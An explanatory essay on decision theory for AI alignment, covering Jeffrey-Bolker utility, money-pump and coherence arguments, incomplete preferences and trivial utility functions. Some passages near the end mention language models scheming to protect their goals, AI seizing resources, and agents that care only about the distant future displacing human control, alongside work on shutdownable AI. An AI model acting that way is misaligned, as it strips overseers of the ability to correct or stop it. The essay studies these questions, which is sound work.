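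A defender of reductive utility can accept all this and count it in the view's favour, as Demski acknowledges. Preferences like these do cause trouble. If waiting also earned the agent a small bonus that grew slightly each day, the agent would have no best plan, because pressing the button a day later would always be better and never pressing it would still be worst. But some ordinary hopes have the same form, which is a reason not to dismiss such preferences as defective and exclude them from a theory of rational agents. Someone who hopes that humanity will survive forever, for example, cares about something that no finite stretch of history can confirm.

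### Values attached to events

Demski's alternative comes from Jeffrey and Bolker, whose theorem is about propositions instead of acts. Demski calls these propositions "events", and an event is anything the agent can think of as happening or not, such as "I press the button today" or "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Events about chairs are as basic as events about quarks. The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", and it gives each event a probability and a desirability, which is how good it would be to learn that the event is true.

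The swim is Savage's own example of an outcome, something with a value that doesn't depend on probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that its value does depend on them. A swimmer might get cramp, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. If she gets cramp she might or might not drown, so the value of a swim with cramp depends on a further probability, and so on. Jeffrey's theory therefore relates the values of events to each other by a rule. If A and B can't both be true, then

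U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, suppose a swimmer who is prone to cramp gives probability 0.2 to swimming without cramp, which she values at 10, and probability 0.3 to swimming with cramp, which she values at 0. The value of the swim is then

(0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 2 / 0.5 = 4

We divide by 0.5 because that is the probability that she swims. If she does swim, the chance of cramp is 0.6, so 4 is the average of 10 and 0, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6.

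The value of 0 for a swim with cramp can be broken down in the same way. Perhaps there is a probability of 0.27 that she gets cramp and reaches the shore, which is worth 2, and a probability of 0.03 that she gets cramp and drowns, which is worth −18. Weighted by probability, these values average to 0, so the swim is still worth 4. She can value the swim at 4 without thinking about drowning, but if she does think about it, her new probabilities and values have to be consistent with the old ones.

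In Bolker's version of the theory, every event can be split into more specific events, so no event describes a world completely. Broome still explains events as sets of possible worlds, but none of these sets contains just one world. Demski thinks we needn't assume that there are complete worlds. Little is lost by giving them up, since an agent that does have a utility function on worlds can average it over the worlds in which an event happens, and the averages will obey the rule. But an agent that begins with values for events doesn't have to be able to evaluate a world.

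Bolker showed under what conditions an agent's preferences between events fit such probabilities and desirabilities. Apart from some technical conditions, his axioms require the preferences to be complete and transitive, and to satisfy averaging and impartiality. Averaging applies to events that can't both happen. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that defends Jeffrey and Bolker's approach, illustrates it with two museums in Los Angeles. If you prefer visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology to visiting the Getty, then visiting one or the other should rank between the two.

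Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good events are equally probable. Each event is combined by "or" with a third event that is better than both. The less probable of the two dilutes the third event less, so if the agent finds the two combinations equally good, the two events must be equally probable. The axiom is that this test gives the same answer whichever third event is used. Broome considers this a little unsatisfactory, because explaining the test already relies on expected utility, but he notes that Savage's theory has the same flaw.

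These axioms leave out independence, which Allais's choosers violate, but they include completeness, so Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to the owner of the egg and the wedding album either.

Jeffrey and Bolker avoid Savage's absurd acts because they don't ask the agent to consider gambles that it thinks are impossible. In other theories, as Broome points out, an agent may have to imagine that a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, events keep the probabilities that the agent actually gives them, but the agent's preferences no longer determine those probabilities. Suppose one farmer thinks a good harvest and a bad one are equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1. Another gives the good harvest a probability of 3/4 and a value of 2/3, and the bad harvest a probability of 1/4 and a value of −2. For both of them, "a good harvest or a bad one" is worth 0. If the rest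 of their numbers differ in the corresponding way, the two farmers agree about every comparison between events. A gamble in which a fair coin decided the harvest would distinguish them, since it would be worth 0 to the first farmer and −2/3 to the second, but Jeffrey's theory leaves it out because the farmers think it is impossible.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives another reason to prefer this approach for agents that are part of the world they think about. Savage's theory treats acts and states as separate kinds of thing, so the agent has no probabilities for its own acts. In Jeffrey's theory, "I press the button today" is an event with a probability, like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites Isaac Levi's criticism that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, and replies by James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz that people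 often need them to deliberate.

Treating acts as events also creates a difficulty about cause and evidence. Broome describes a game between twins who think very much alike. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. Say one twin is 90% sure that her sister will do whatever she does. Then the desirability of acting nice is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her choice has no effect on her sister's, and acting nasty gets her more whatever her sister does, so most people think that a self-interested twin should act nasty. Broome answers that desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. The twin should be pleased to learn that she is going to act nice, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly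 treats the theory as a way of describing beliefs and desires, which one can combine with a rule for choosing acts only by what they cause.

### The button again

An agent with values for events can handle the button without reading to the end of history. It needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises as the days go by. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses the button and a probability of 2^−(t+2) that it presses it on day t, counting from day 0. The chances for the first few days are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and over all days they add up to 1/2. At the start the expected value is

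1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0

If day 0 passes without a press, the 1/4 drops out. Pressing on some later day had a probability of 1/4, and never pressing had a probability of 1/2. Out of the 3/4 that is left, pressing now has a chance of 1/3:

1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × (−10) ≈ −3.3

After a second day without a press, the chance of ever pressing is (1/8) / (5/8) = 1/5, and the expected value is 1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × (−10) = −6. The expected value keeps falling towards −10 with each further day without a press. The agent can calculate each of these numbers quickly, even though no program can compute the utility of a whole history.

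An agent with these numbers would press the button immediately, since pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less. Demski offers the example only to show that an agent can consistently revise its values for events when utility isn't a computable function of worlds. He doesn't claim to have solved the paradox, which is about how an agent can know whether it will keep putting something off.

The example may also be unusually easy. Another review under Demski's post, much more critical than Pace's, changes how the days are decided. At the beginning of time, someone picks a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each of its digits. The button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Such a world is easy to simulate one day at a time. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever stops, known as Chaitin's constant,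 which no program can compute to any desired accuracy. So in this world the agent can't compute the expected value either. A world's utility may be uncomputable even when all the expected values an agent needs are computable, but the reviewer doubts that this happens often enough to matter.

Demski's preferred version of the theory is meant to handle problems like this. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical statements that one hasn't had time to prove or refute. The method works rather like a betting market, with prices serving as probabilities. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody could too easily find a set of bets that it would accept and be sure to lose money on. Utility is then a quantity that the agent is uncertain about and keeps estimating, not a function of anything. The agent can have an estimate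 for the random program's button without ever computing the exact probability.

If waiting has some benefit, an agent of this kind could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it one day. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that beliefs about uncomputable questions become correct, and whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating can be such a question. Nobody could show that the agent is inconsistent, because no day ever comes when its belief is proved false. Demski says that if people had built such a system, they might strongly object to what it was doing. He counts how to correct it as an alignment problem, but his post doesn't solve it.

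### When the picture of the world changes

In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose an agent from that time likes warm houses and has a reductive utility function. The function takes a description of the world and returns a higher number the more caloric the description places in the rooms. Later the agent learns that heat is the motion of particles. Its new descriptions of the world don't mention caloric, so either no house counts as warm or the function can't be applied at all. The critical reviewer calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a picture of what kinds of things there are. The reviewer agrees with Demski that this is a real problem for reductive utility, because an agent shouldn't have to know the final laws of physics before it can want something.

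People don't stop wanting warm houses when they learn about particles. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory can describe this more naturally, because the agent can attach its value to the event "the house is warm", which mentions neither caloric nor particles. When the agent learns some physics, it adds new events and keeps the old one. But it still has to work out which motions of particles count as a warm house, and the averaging rule doesn't help with that. An agent could decide that a house is warm whenever the thermometer on the wall reads 20 degrees, heat the thermometer with a match, and still satisfy the rule. The reviewer therefore thinks that the theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events, explain how observations change the values of those events, and prove something useful about how the resulting agent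 behaves. The reviewer says that Demski apparently expects logical induction to supply all this but hasn't shown that it does.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, work out one part of the problem, the case where an agent divides a familiar option into finer ones. For example, a collector values buying jade at 4 and buying amber at 5. She then learns that jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and has to decide how much she likes each. London and Mohseni assume that her present value for jade equals the value she expects to give it after thinking it over, because if she expected to end up valuing it more, she should value it more already. She can still expect one mineral to turn out to be worth 7 to her and the other 1, if she thinks she would be equally likely to buy either, since these average to 4.

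She gains from thinking it over. Beforehand, her best option was amber, with a utility of 5. Afterwards, she can buy the mineral she likes better, with a utility of 7. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to benefit from pausing to refine its values before it acts. They also apply the idea to conflicts, using the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, splitting the fruit or fighting over it. When they think about why they want it, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can both be satisfied.

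The caloric case is harder than the jade case. London and Mohseni require the finer options to divide the old option exactly, as jadeite and nephrite divide jade, but the agent that learned about particles had to give up the concept its utility function depended on. Their assumption about expected values also permits large changes. A collector who values jade at 4 may think reflection is equally likely to move the value to 14 or to −6. Her expected value is still 4, even though she can be quite sure that the value will change. Keeping an AI system's goals the same as it learned more about the world would require a stronger guarantee.

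The reviewer also argues that one can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, by using infra-Bayesian physicalism. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability for each event, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent may have a set of rival probability assignments and judges an option by the worst expected utility that any of them gives. The reviewer concedes that the proposal has limitations, but thinks it shows that an agent can have a utility function and still cope with a changing picture of the world. As for the button, the reviewer sees no proof that anybody needs uncomputable utilities, and would rather theorists first studied agents with computable ones, which they don't yet understand very well.

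In a reply under the post, Demski concedes that he made reductive utility more extreme than it had to be, partly because another alignment researcher had said similar things to him around 2019. He had wanted to make three points: one can define beliefs on events without mentioning worlds, one can do the same for utility, and if utility is defined on events, it is less strange to suppose that no computable function on worlds underlies it. Instead of arguing for these separately, he writes, "I set up a false dichotomy for illustration". Somebody can accept the first two points and still think that every sensible utility function is computable. One can also keep a utility function on worlds but describe the worlds in terms of houses and people instead of particles.

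## Whether avoiding losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents that satisfy its axioms, and people often don't. Many alignment researchers have nonetheless expected advanced AI to satisfy them, because they think an agent that violates them will keep throwing away things it wants. This is the coherence argument, which usually runs as follows:

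1. Theorems show that unless an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The usual example is paying for something you could have kept for free. In the conclusion, "utility" has only its as-if sense.

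The argument seems to go back to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from an agent's need to avoid vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and so keeps paying for taxis that take them in a circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, gave the best-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He says that many theorems point to the same mathematical structure. He admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but thinks that a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies might be too subtle for humans to notice. In a footnote he adds that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments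 that one ought to exist.

### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and will pay $1 to swap her ticket for one she prefers. She holds a ticket to Cardiff. A travel agent offers her Amsterdam for that ticket and $1, and she accepts. She then pays $1 to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, and another $1 to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. This series of trades, called a money pump, leaves her with the ticket she started with and $3 less. After ten rounds she will be $30 poorer.

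She has reason to mind the trades, even though each dollar bought her a ticket she preferred. She also prefers a Cardiff ticket and $3 to a Cardiff ticket alone, and she could have kept the ticket and the money by refusing to trade. The argument works only if she cares about the money, or about something else she uses up, such as time.

Preferences like hers can arise fairly naturally. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In those cases she prefers less sugar, for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

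A well-known reply is that the victim may see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* calls this the foresight response. Suppose that the first two swaps are free, only the last costs a dollar, and the traveller knows this from the start. She can reason backwards. If she holds the Bangkok ticket, she will pay to swap it for Cardiff. Accepting Bangkok therefore means ending up with Cardiff and a dollar less, and she would rather have Amsterdam. So she takes Amsterdam and stops there, having paid nothing.

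Dougherty answers with a modified set of trades, and Gustafsson proposes another, in which the travel agent asks for the payment at the beginning. The traveller again holds a Cardiff ticket and knows that the agent will make up to three offers. If she accepts one, he makes no more.

- She can pay $1 and keep her Cardiff ticket.
- If she refuses, she can swap Cardiff for Bangkok.
- If she refuses again, she can swap Cardiff for Amsterdam.

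She would accept the Amsterdam offer, since she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Knowing this, she would accept the earlier Bangkok offer, because she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, which she would get by refusing. So at the start she is choosing between Bangkok and paying $1 to keep her Cardiff ticket. She prefers to pay, though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer. If her preferences don't change when all the amounts shift by a penny, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until she pays more than a million dollars.

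This is a strong case against cyclic preferences, and it holds even if the traveller has foresight. But an agent can avoid cyclic preferences without coming close to maximising expected utility. The woman choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, for example, has neither cyclic preferences nor a utility function.

### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that none of the theorems people cite for the coherence argument states its first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms about preferences, without reference to dominated strategies. Cox's theorem, also often cited, shows only that degrees of belief work like probabilities if they satisfy certain conditions. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so, after ruling out cycles, assumed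 a ranking without gaps.

Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, because a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose a bookmaker thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6, and the probability that the match is cancelled if it rains is 0.7. She gives rain and a cancellation together a probability of 0.2, although it should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. She will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 at these prices, and the "cancelled if it rains" tickets are refunded if it stays dry. A customer sells her ten rain tickets for $6 and ten "cancelled if it rains" tickets for $7, and buys ten "rain and cancelled" tickets for $2. He has then received a net $11 before the weather is known.

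- If it stays dry, he refunds $7 and keeps $4.
- If it rains and the match goes ahead, he pays $10 on the rain tickets and keeps $1.
- If it rains and the match is off, he pays $20 and collects $10, and again keeps $1.

The bookmaker loses every time. A similar argument shows that she can lose for certain if she revises her probabilities wrongly when she learns something.

Yudkowsky concedes that no sane bookmaker buys and sells bets at the same price. A dollar lost may also matter more to her than a dollar won. He regards the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that needs only a preference for more apples over fewer. But even if we grant all this, the conclusion is only about beliefs, not preferences. Someone torn between law and philosophy could have flawless probabilities for how each career would go and still have a preferential gap between them.

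Yudkowsky considers the real argument to be the statistician Abraham Wald's Complete Class Theorem, though he says he doesn't know how to turn it into a simple demonstration. A small example gives some of the idea. A doctor must decide how to treat fevers that may be bacterial or viral. Always treating them as bacterial scores 10 if they are bacterial and 0 if they are viral. Always treating them as viral scores 0 if they are bacterial and 10 if they are viral. A third policy is to rely on a poor test, which scores 4 in both cases. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two policies averages 5 in both cases, so it dominates relying on the test. Relying on the test also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever the probability of a bacterial fever. If that probability is p, the first two policies have expected scores of 10p and 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is always 5 or more,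 while the test's expected score is always 4.

If the test's score rose to 6 in both cases, nothing would dominate it any longer, and it would have the highest expected score for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. The theorem generalises this. A policy (a rule for what to do given each possible observation) is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a chance above zero.

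This is much closer to what the coherence argument needs, since it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. But the example relied on a single score for each result. If the doctor had a preferential gap between a long life in pain and a shorter one in comfort, such scores could not represent the doctor's preferences. Wald's theorem shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated policies must weigh circumstances as if by probabilities. It assumes completeness and transitivity, which the coherence argument was also supposed to establish.

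Yudkowsky also offers a money pump against people who make Allais's choices. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A fair coin toss decides whether she gets to play. A switch decides which prize she plays for, and it starts at $1 million. Before the toss, setting the switch to $5 million would give her a 45% chance of that prize instead of a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to do it. If she wins the toss, her choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to set the switch back.

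This version is open to the foresight response, because anyone who knows she will switch back has no reason to pay the first penny. Gustafsson claims to have a more careful money pump for independence, and others for completeness and transitivity, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) disputes his claim about independence, arguing that an agent can drop that axiom without becoming exploitable. A defender can say that such agents rank whole courses of events from the start, so the coin toss gives them no reason to change their minds.

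According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The case that avoiding losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility therefore depends on whether a money pump can establish completeness.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought Thornley was using the term "coherence theorem" oddly. He said that ordinary-English statements of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and he offered a short theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no series of moves can bring it back to where it started with less money, then its preferences contain no three-step cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles isn't the same as maximising expected utility. Shah himself noted that giving the agent a price for every move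 assumes that its preferences are complete. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics, and Shah agreed that coherence alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, since one also has to argue that the AI will have goals.

Another reader suggested that the theorems might make the conclusion highly probable without proving it. That could be so, but the suggestion needs an argument that an advanced AI would probably have complete preferences.

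### The egg, the album and the dollar

In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a two-trade money pump for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman owns the egg (A). A dealer who has found her wedding album (B) offers to swap it for the egg. If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar, which would leave her with the egg and a dollar less (A−). She prefers A to A−, but she has a preferential gap between B and A, and between B and A−.

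```
First offer
 ├─ refuse: A (the egg)
 └─ accept: second offer
             ├─ refuse: B (the album)
             └─ accept: A− (the egg, a dollar poorer)
```

She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg with a dollar less, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

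But her preferences don't require her to do this. The traveller with cyclic preferences had to pay or choose something she liked less, whereas the egg's owner can refuse either offer without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump non-forcing and agrees that it is a poor scheme for the dealer, who may end up having only traded the album for the egg.

Thornley proposes removing even the risk with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. Once the woman has given up the egg for the album, the policy forbids her to take the egg with a dollar less. She keeps the album, which she does not consider worse than the egg.

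Thornley argues that the policy can never force an agent to choose an option it likes less than another available one, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. Suppose the policy did force such a choice. The agent turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z, although it likes Z even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse than X, and would have taken X. So the situation can't arise, and Thornley says that the proof extends easily to longer series of choices.

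An agent could still lose out if it doesn't know which trades are coming or can't look ahead. Thornley blames such losses on ignorance or poor reasoning, not on the agent's preferences. This seems fair, because even an expected utility maximiser can turn down a lottery ticket that later wins.

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. When the dealer makes his second offer, the woman can no longer get the egg on its original terms, and her having turned it down doesn't affect what it is rational for her to choose now. On this view she may accept the second offer, so she is safe only if she refuses the first. Gustafsson thinks she is rationally required to do so, as a precaution.

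He then turns this precaution against her. She owns the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

- pay $1 and keep the egg
- pay $2 and keep the egg
- swap the egg for the album
- swap the egg for the album and pay $1

If she reached the last offer, she might accept or refuse it, since she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album with a dollar less. So refusing the plain swap could leave her with the album and a dollar less, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. As a precaution, she would accept the plain swap. One step earlier, she would therefore be choosing between the album and the egg with $2 less, and might take either. If she refuses to pay $1 at the start, she risks paying $2 and can't get anything she prefers to the egg with $1 less, so she pays the dollar. She could have kept the egg for free by refusing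 all four offers, but this time her preferences and her caution forced her to pay.

Someone following Thornley's policy would not need to pay. She would know that after refusing to pay $1 she would never pay $2, and that after refusing the plain swap she would never accept the swap that costs an extra dollar. Gustafsson considers a similar case, in which the agent is certain how it will break ties later, and replies that this defence conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

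The disagreement is over that principle. It has some appeal as a rule of rationality, because it can seem odd to let an option that no longer exists decide between two that do. But the coherence argument is meant to predict how machines will behave, and a machine can store a list of what it has turned down and check the list before each choice. An engineer who wanted it to do so would not change the design just because the egg was a sunk cost, especially since a machine that ignored its list would lose money.

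### Pizza by committee

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, originally thought that agents with incomplete preferences were safe from exploitation. His 2019 post *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. Wentworth suggested modelling such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade.

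He later changed his mind, and in 2023 he and David Lorell argued that such a committee would turn itself into a utility maximiser. They cast themselves as the two members, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

The committee accepts a trade only if both members prefer the new pizza. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

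They could do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The contract might be unfair if one kind of offer were more common. Suppose that over many evenings it would lead to 30 trades from mushroom to anchovy and 60 from anchovy to pepperoni. David would lose more anchovy than he gained. So they make his concession depend on a coin toss, which brings the 60 down to 30 on average. The expected amount of anchovy is now the same as without the contract, and 30 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. Each member expects to gain 30 units of utility.

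Under the contract, the committee also ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, at least when the toss goes John's way, so its preferences have become more complete. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a preferential gap between each of them and a third. When no such trio is left, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to keep making such advance commitments until it becomes a utility maximiser.

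Thornley answered that they had considered only one way of making decisions with incomplete preferences. Their committee looks at each trade separately and rejects it if either member objects. Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and can then swap the album for the egg and an extra dollar. If she accepts only trades that she strictly prefers, she keeps the egg and misses the extra dollar. An agent that looks ahead can instead follow a rule that Thornley calls Caprice. It would see that it could end up with the egg and the dollar, so it would make at least the first trade. It might then keep the album or trade it for the egg and the dollar, and neither outcome is worse than the egg it began with. The agent avoids the loss without a contract, and its preferences are still incomplete.

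If the agent can't look ahead, it doesn't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer might know, and might fix the agent's preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility, and add that evolution or the training of an AI could play the designer's part. But Thornley shows that completing the preferences needn't help even then. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses the egg with probability p and the album otherwise. There is an even chance that choosing the album would have led to an offer of the egg and an extra dollar, and an even chance that choosing the egg would have led to an offer of the album and an extra dollar. The probability that the agent misses the better offer is

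0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so making it always choose the egg, or always the album, gains nothing. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, a designer can reduce the probability of a miss to 0.4 by making the agent always choose the album. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and then the agent could use Caprice.

Wentworth's main objection to Caprice was that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. He also doubted that we can learn much about a large, messy world from small decision trees. Thornley replied that an agent can treat uncertain offers as lotteries. If there is a 50% chance that the dealer will come back with the egg and a dollar, swapping the egg for the album is a gamble, with probabilities that depend partly on what the owner would do if the dealer came back. She may prefer the gamble, prefer the egg,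 or have a preferential gap between them. Whichever is true, she never has to pass up something that looked better at the time.

Sami Petersen has formalised this idea for a similar rule. His result holds however large or complicated the tree of choices is. Given what it knows and values, an agent that follows his rule can't expect to do better through some other sequence of actions, though it may still lose out if its beliefs are wrong. This seems to answer Wentworth's worry about small trees. Contracts between subagents may also be harder to arrange than the pizza example suggests. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that the subagents might disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no such contract that looks good to both.

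Thornley concedes that although an agent with incomplete preferences needn't complete them to avoid losses, it may not resist if something else pushes it to do so. This matters to him because he hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. An agent has a reason to protect its preferences, since it would satisfy them less well if they changed, but it has no such reason to protect a gap. If the egg's owner came to prefer the album, she would start choosing albums and lose nothing she now prefers. Some of her gaps may also close in practice as she makes choices and sticks to them under Thornley's policy.

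### What minds might grow into

Gustafsson thinks that whether you are rational can't depend on your luck in avoiding a dealer with exactly the right series of offers, so for him it doesn't matter how likely you are to meet one. The likelihood does matter a great deal for predicting what AI will do, because an agent that never meets the dealer loses nothing by being exploitable, and removing every inconsistency would use up time and computing power. The philosopher Adam Bales examined the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility and concluded that it fails.

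Defenders of coherence can argue better from scarcity than from dishonest dealers. Wentworth observes that even a bacterium searching for food has to use limited resources efficiently. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have bought the machine instead, saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. If he wastes no opportunities of this sort, he will act roughly as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds that idea repellent.

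This is a reason to expect some consistency from any system under pressure to get results, at least where the results and the resources are easy to measure, but it is less clear how much. The administrator already had a complete ranking of results, since more lives were always better. Wentworth, who believes in the general approach, said he knew of no theorems about agents that are only approximately coherent, as every real agent would be.

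*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a LessWrong post, asks whether a mind that grows more capable must become an expected utility maximiser with fixed goals, or whether this is only one of several forms that could be stable. People sometimes calculate expected utilities and guard their goals against change, but they also act on friendships, traditions and whims. The post suggests that people may act like maximisers partly because somebody discovered the mathematics of maximisers and others adopted it as a model of how to think. Those who believe in the model get better at following it, at least for a while. Language models that scheme to protect their goals might similarly be imitating what people have written about AI.

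The post's one tentative example of another stable form is an economy. Economies become more powerful over time, but they have no fixed utility function, because money and influence keep passing between people with different goals. They also violate independence. Suppose a flood becomes possible, and those who fear it most spend their savings on preparing for it. Even if the flood never comes, its possibility has changed what the economy produces, because those people now have less money and so less influence. The post acknowledges that it has no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself against thieves and armies, but it also has none of how a maximiser could stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

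Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that it is clearer to ask what a mind cares about. He thinks that any intelligent mind must care to some extent about the future, but that it can also care about following norms or being helpful now. He has seen no good argument for the view, held by some people, that concern for the distant future will eliminate such motives as a mind becomes more reflective, since a mind that wants to be helpful would not normally choose to stop wanting it. He worries more about competition because, other things being equal, an AI that cares only about the distant future will have more effect on it than one that also cares about leaving humans in control.

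The post leaves open whether this means maximisers would take over. A mind whose only goal was to explore one branch of mathematics might benefit from discoveries in other branches. Supervising researchers takes resources, so it might do better to create some who loved mathematics for its own sake and leave them alone. It would then have achieved its goal by filling the world with minds that don't share that goal.

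## What would make it true that an agent has a utility function

Suppose the coherence argument succeeded, and every advanced AI acted as if it maximised expected utility. As Schwarz noted, any behaviour at all would fit that description. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct the utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the robot's next action, and define

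U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot earns 1 at each step for doing what it actually does, and would have earned 0 at any step where it did something else, so no other behaviour scores higher. A utility function can be built the same way for any person, good or bad, and even for a stone.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't exclude any of these. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who only watches what the robot does never sees it choose between lotteries. That leaves transitivity, which the observer can satisfy by ranking the history the robot produced above all the others.

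The trick depends on letting utility vary with the whole history. Suppose it can depend only on how much money the robot has at the end of the day. On Monday the robot takes $10 when it could have had $7, and on Tuesday it takes $7 when it could have had $10. A function on histories can fit both choices by treating $7 on a Tuesday as the better result, but a function of final money can't give $10 both a higher and a lower number than $7. It could give both sums the same number, but then it would fit any other pair of choices between them equally well and predict nothing.

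Money pumps rely on a restriction of this kind. Grace (2021) observes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't necessarily wasted her money, because she may have wanted to spend some time in Paris.

The worry that AI systems will seize resources also depends on restricting which utility functions count. A robot that wanted as much twitching as possible in the future would have a reason to secure electricity and spare parts. Shah's function gives the robot no such reason, because a robot that breaks down and lies still is also doing what it would do, so its utility is just as high. The claim that an agent has a utility function tells us something about the agent only if we have a reason to exclude functions like Shah's.

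### Predicting more with less

One proposal is that an agent has a utility function only if the function describes its behaviour more briefly than a list of its habits would. A commuter might take the train, catch the bus when the trains are on strike, and set off early when the roads are icy. "She wants to be at work by nine" covers all three habits and also suggests what she will do if the bus breaks down. The twitching robot's utility function contains a list of its twitches, so it is no shorter than the list. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its shortest possible description.

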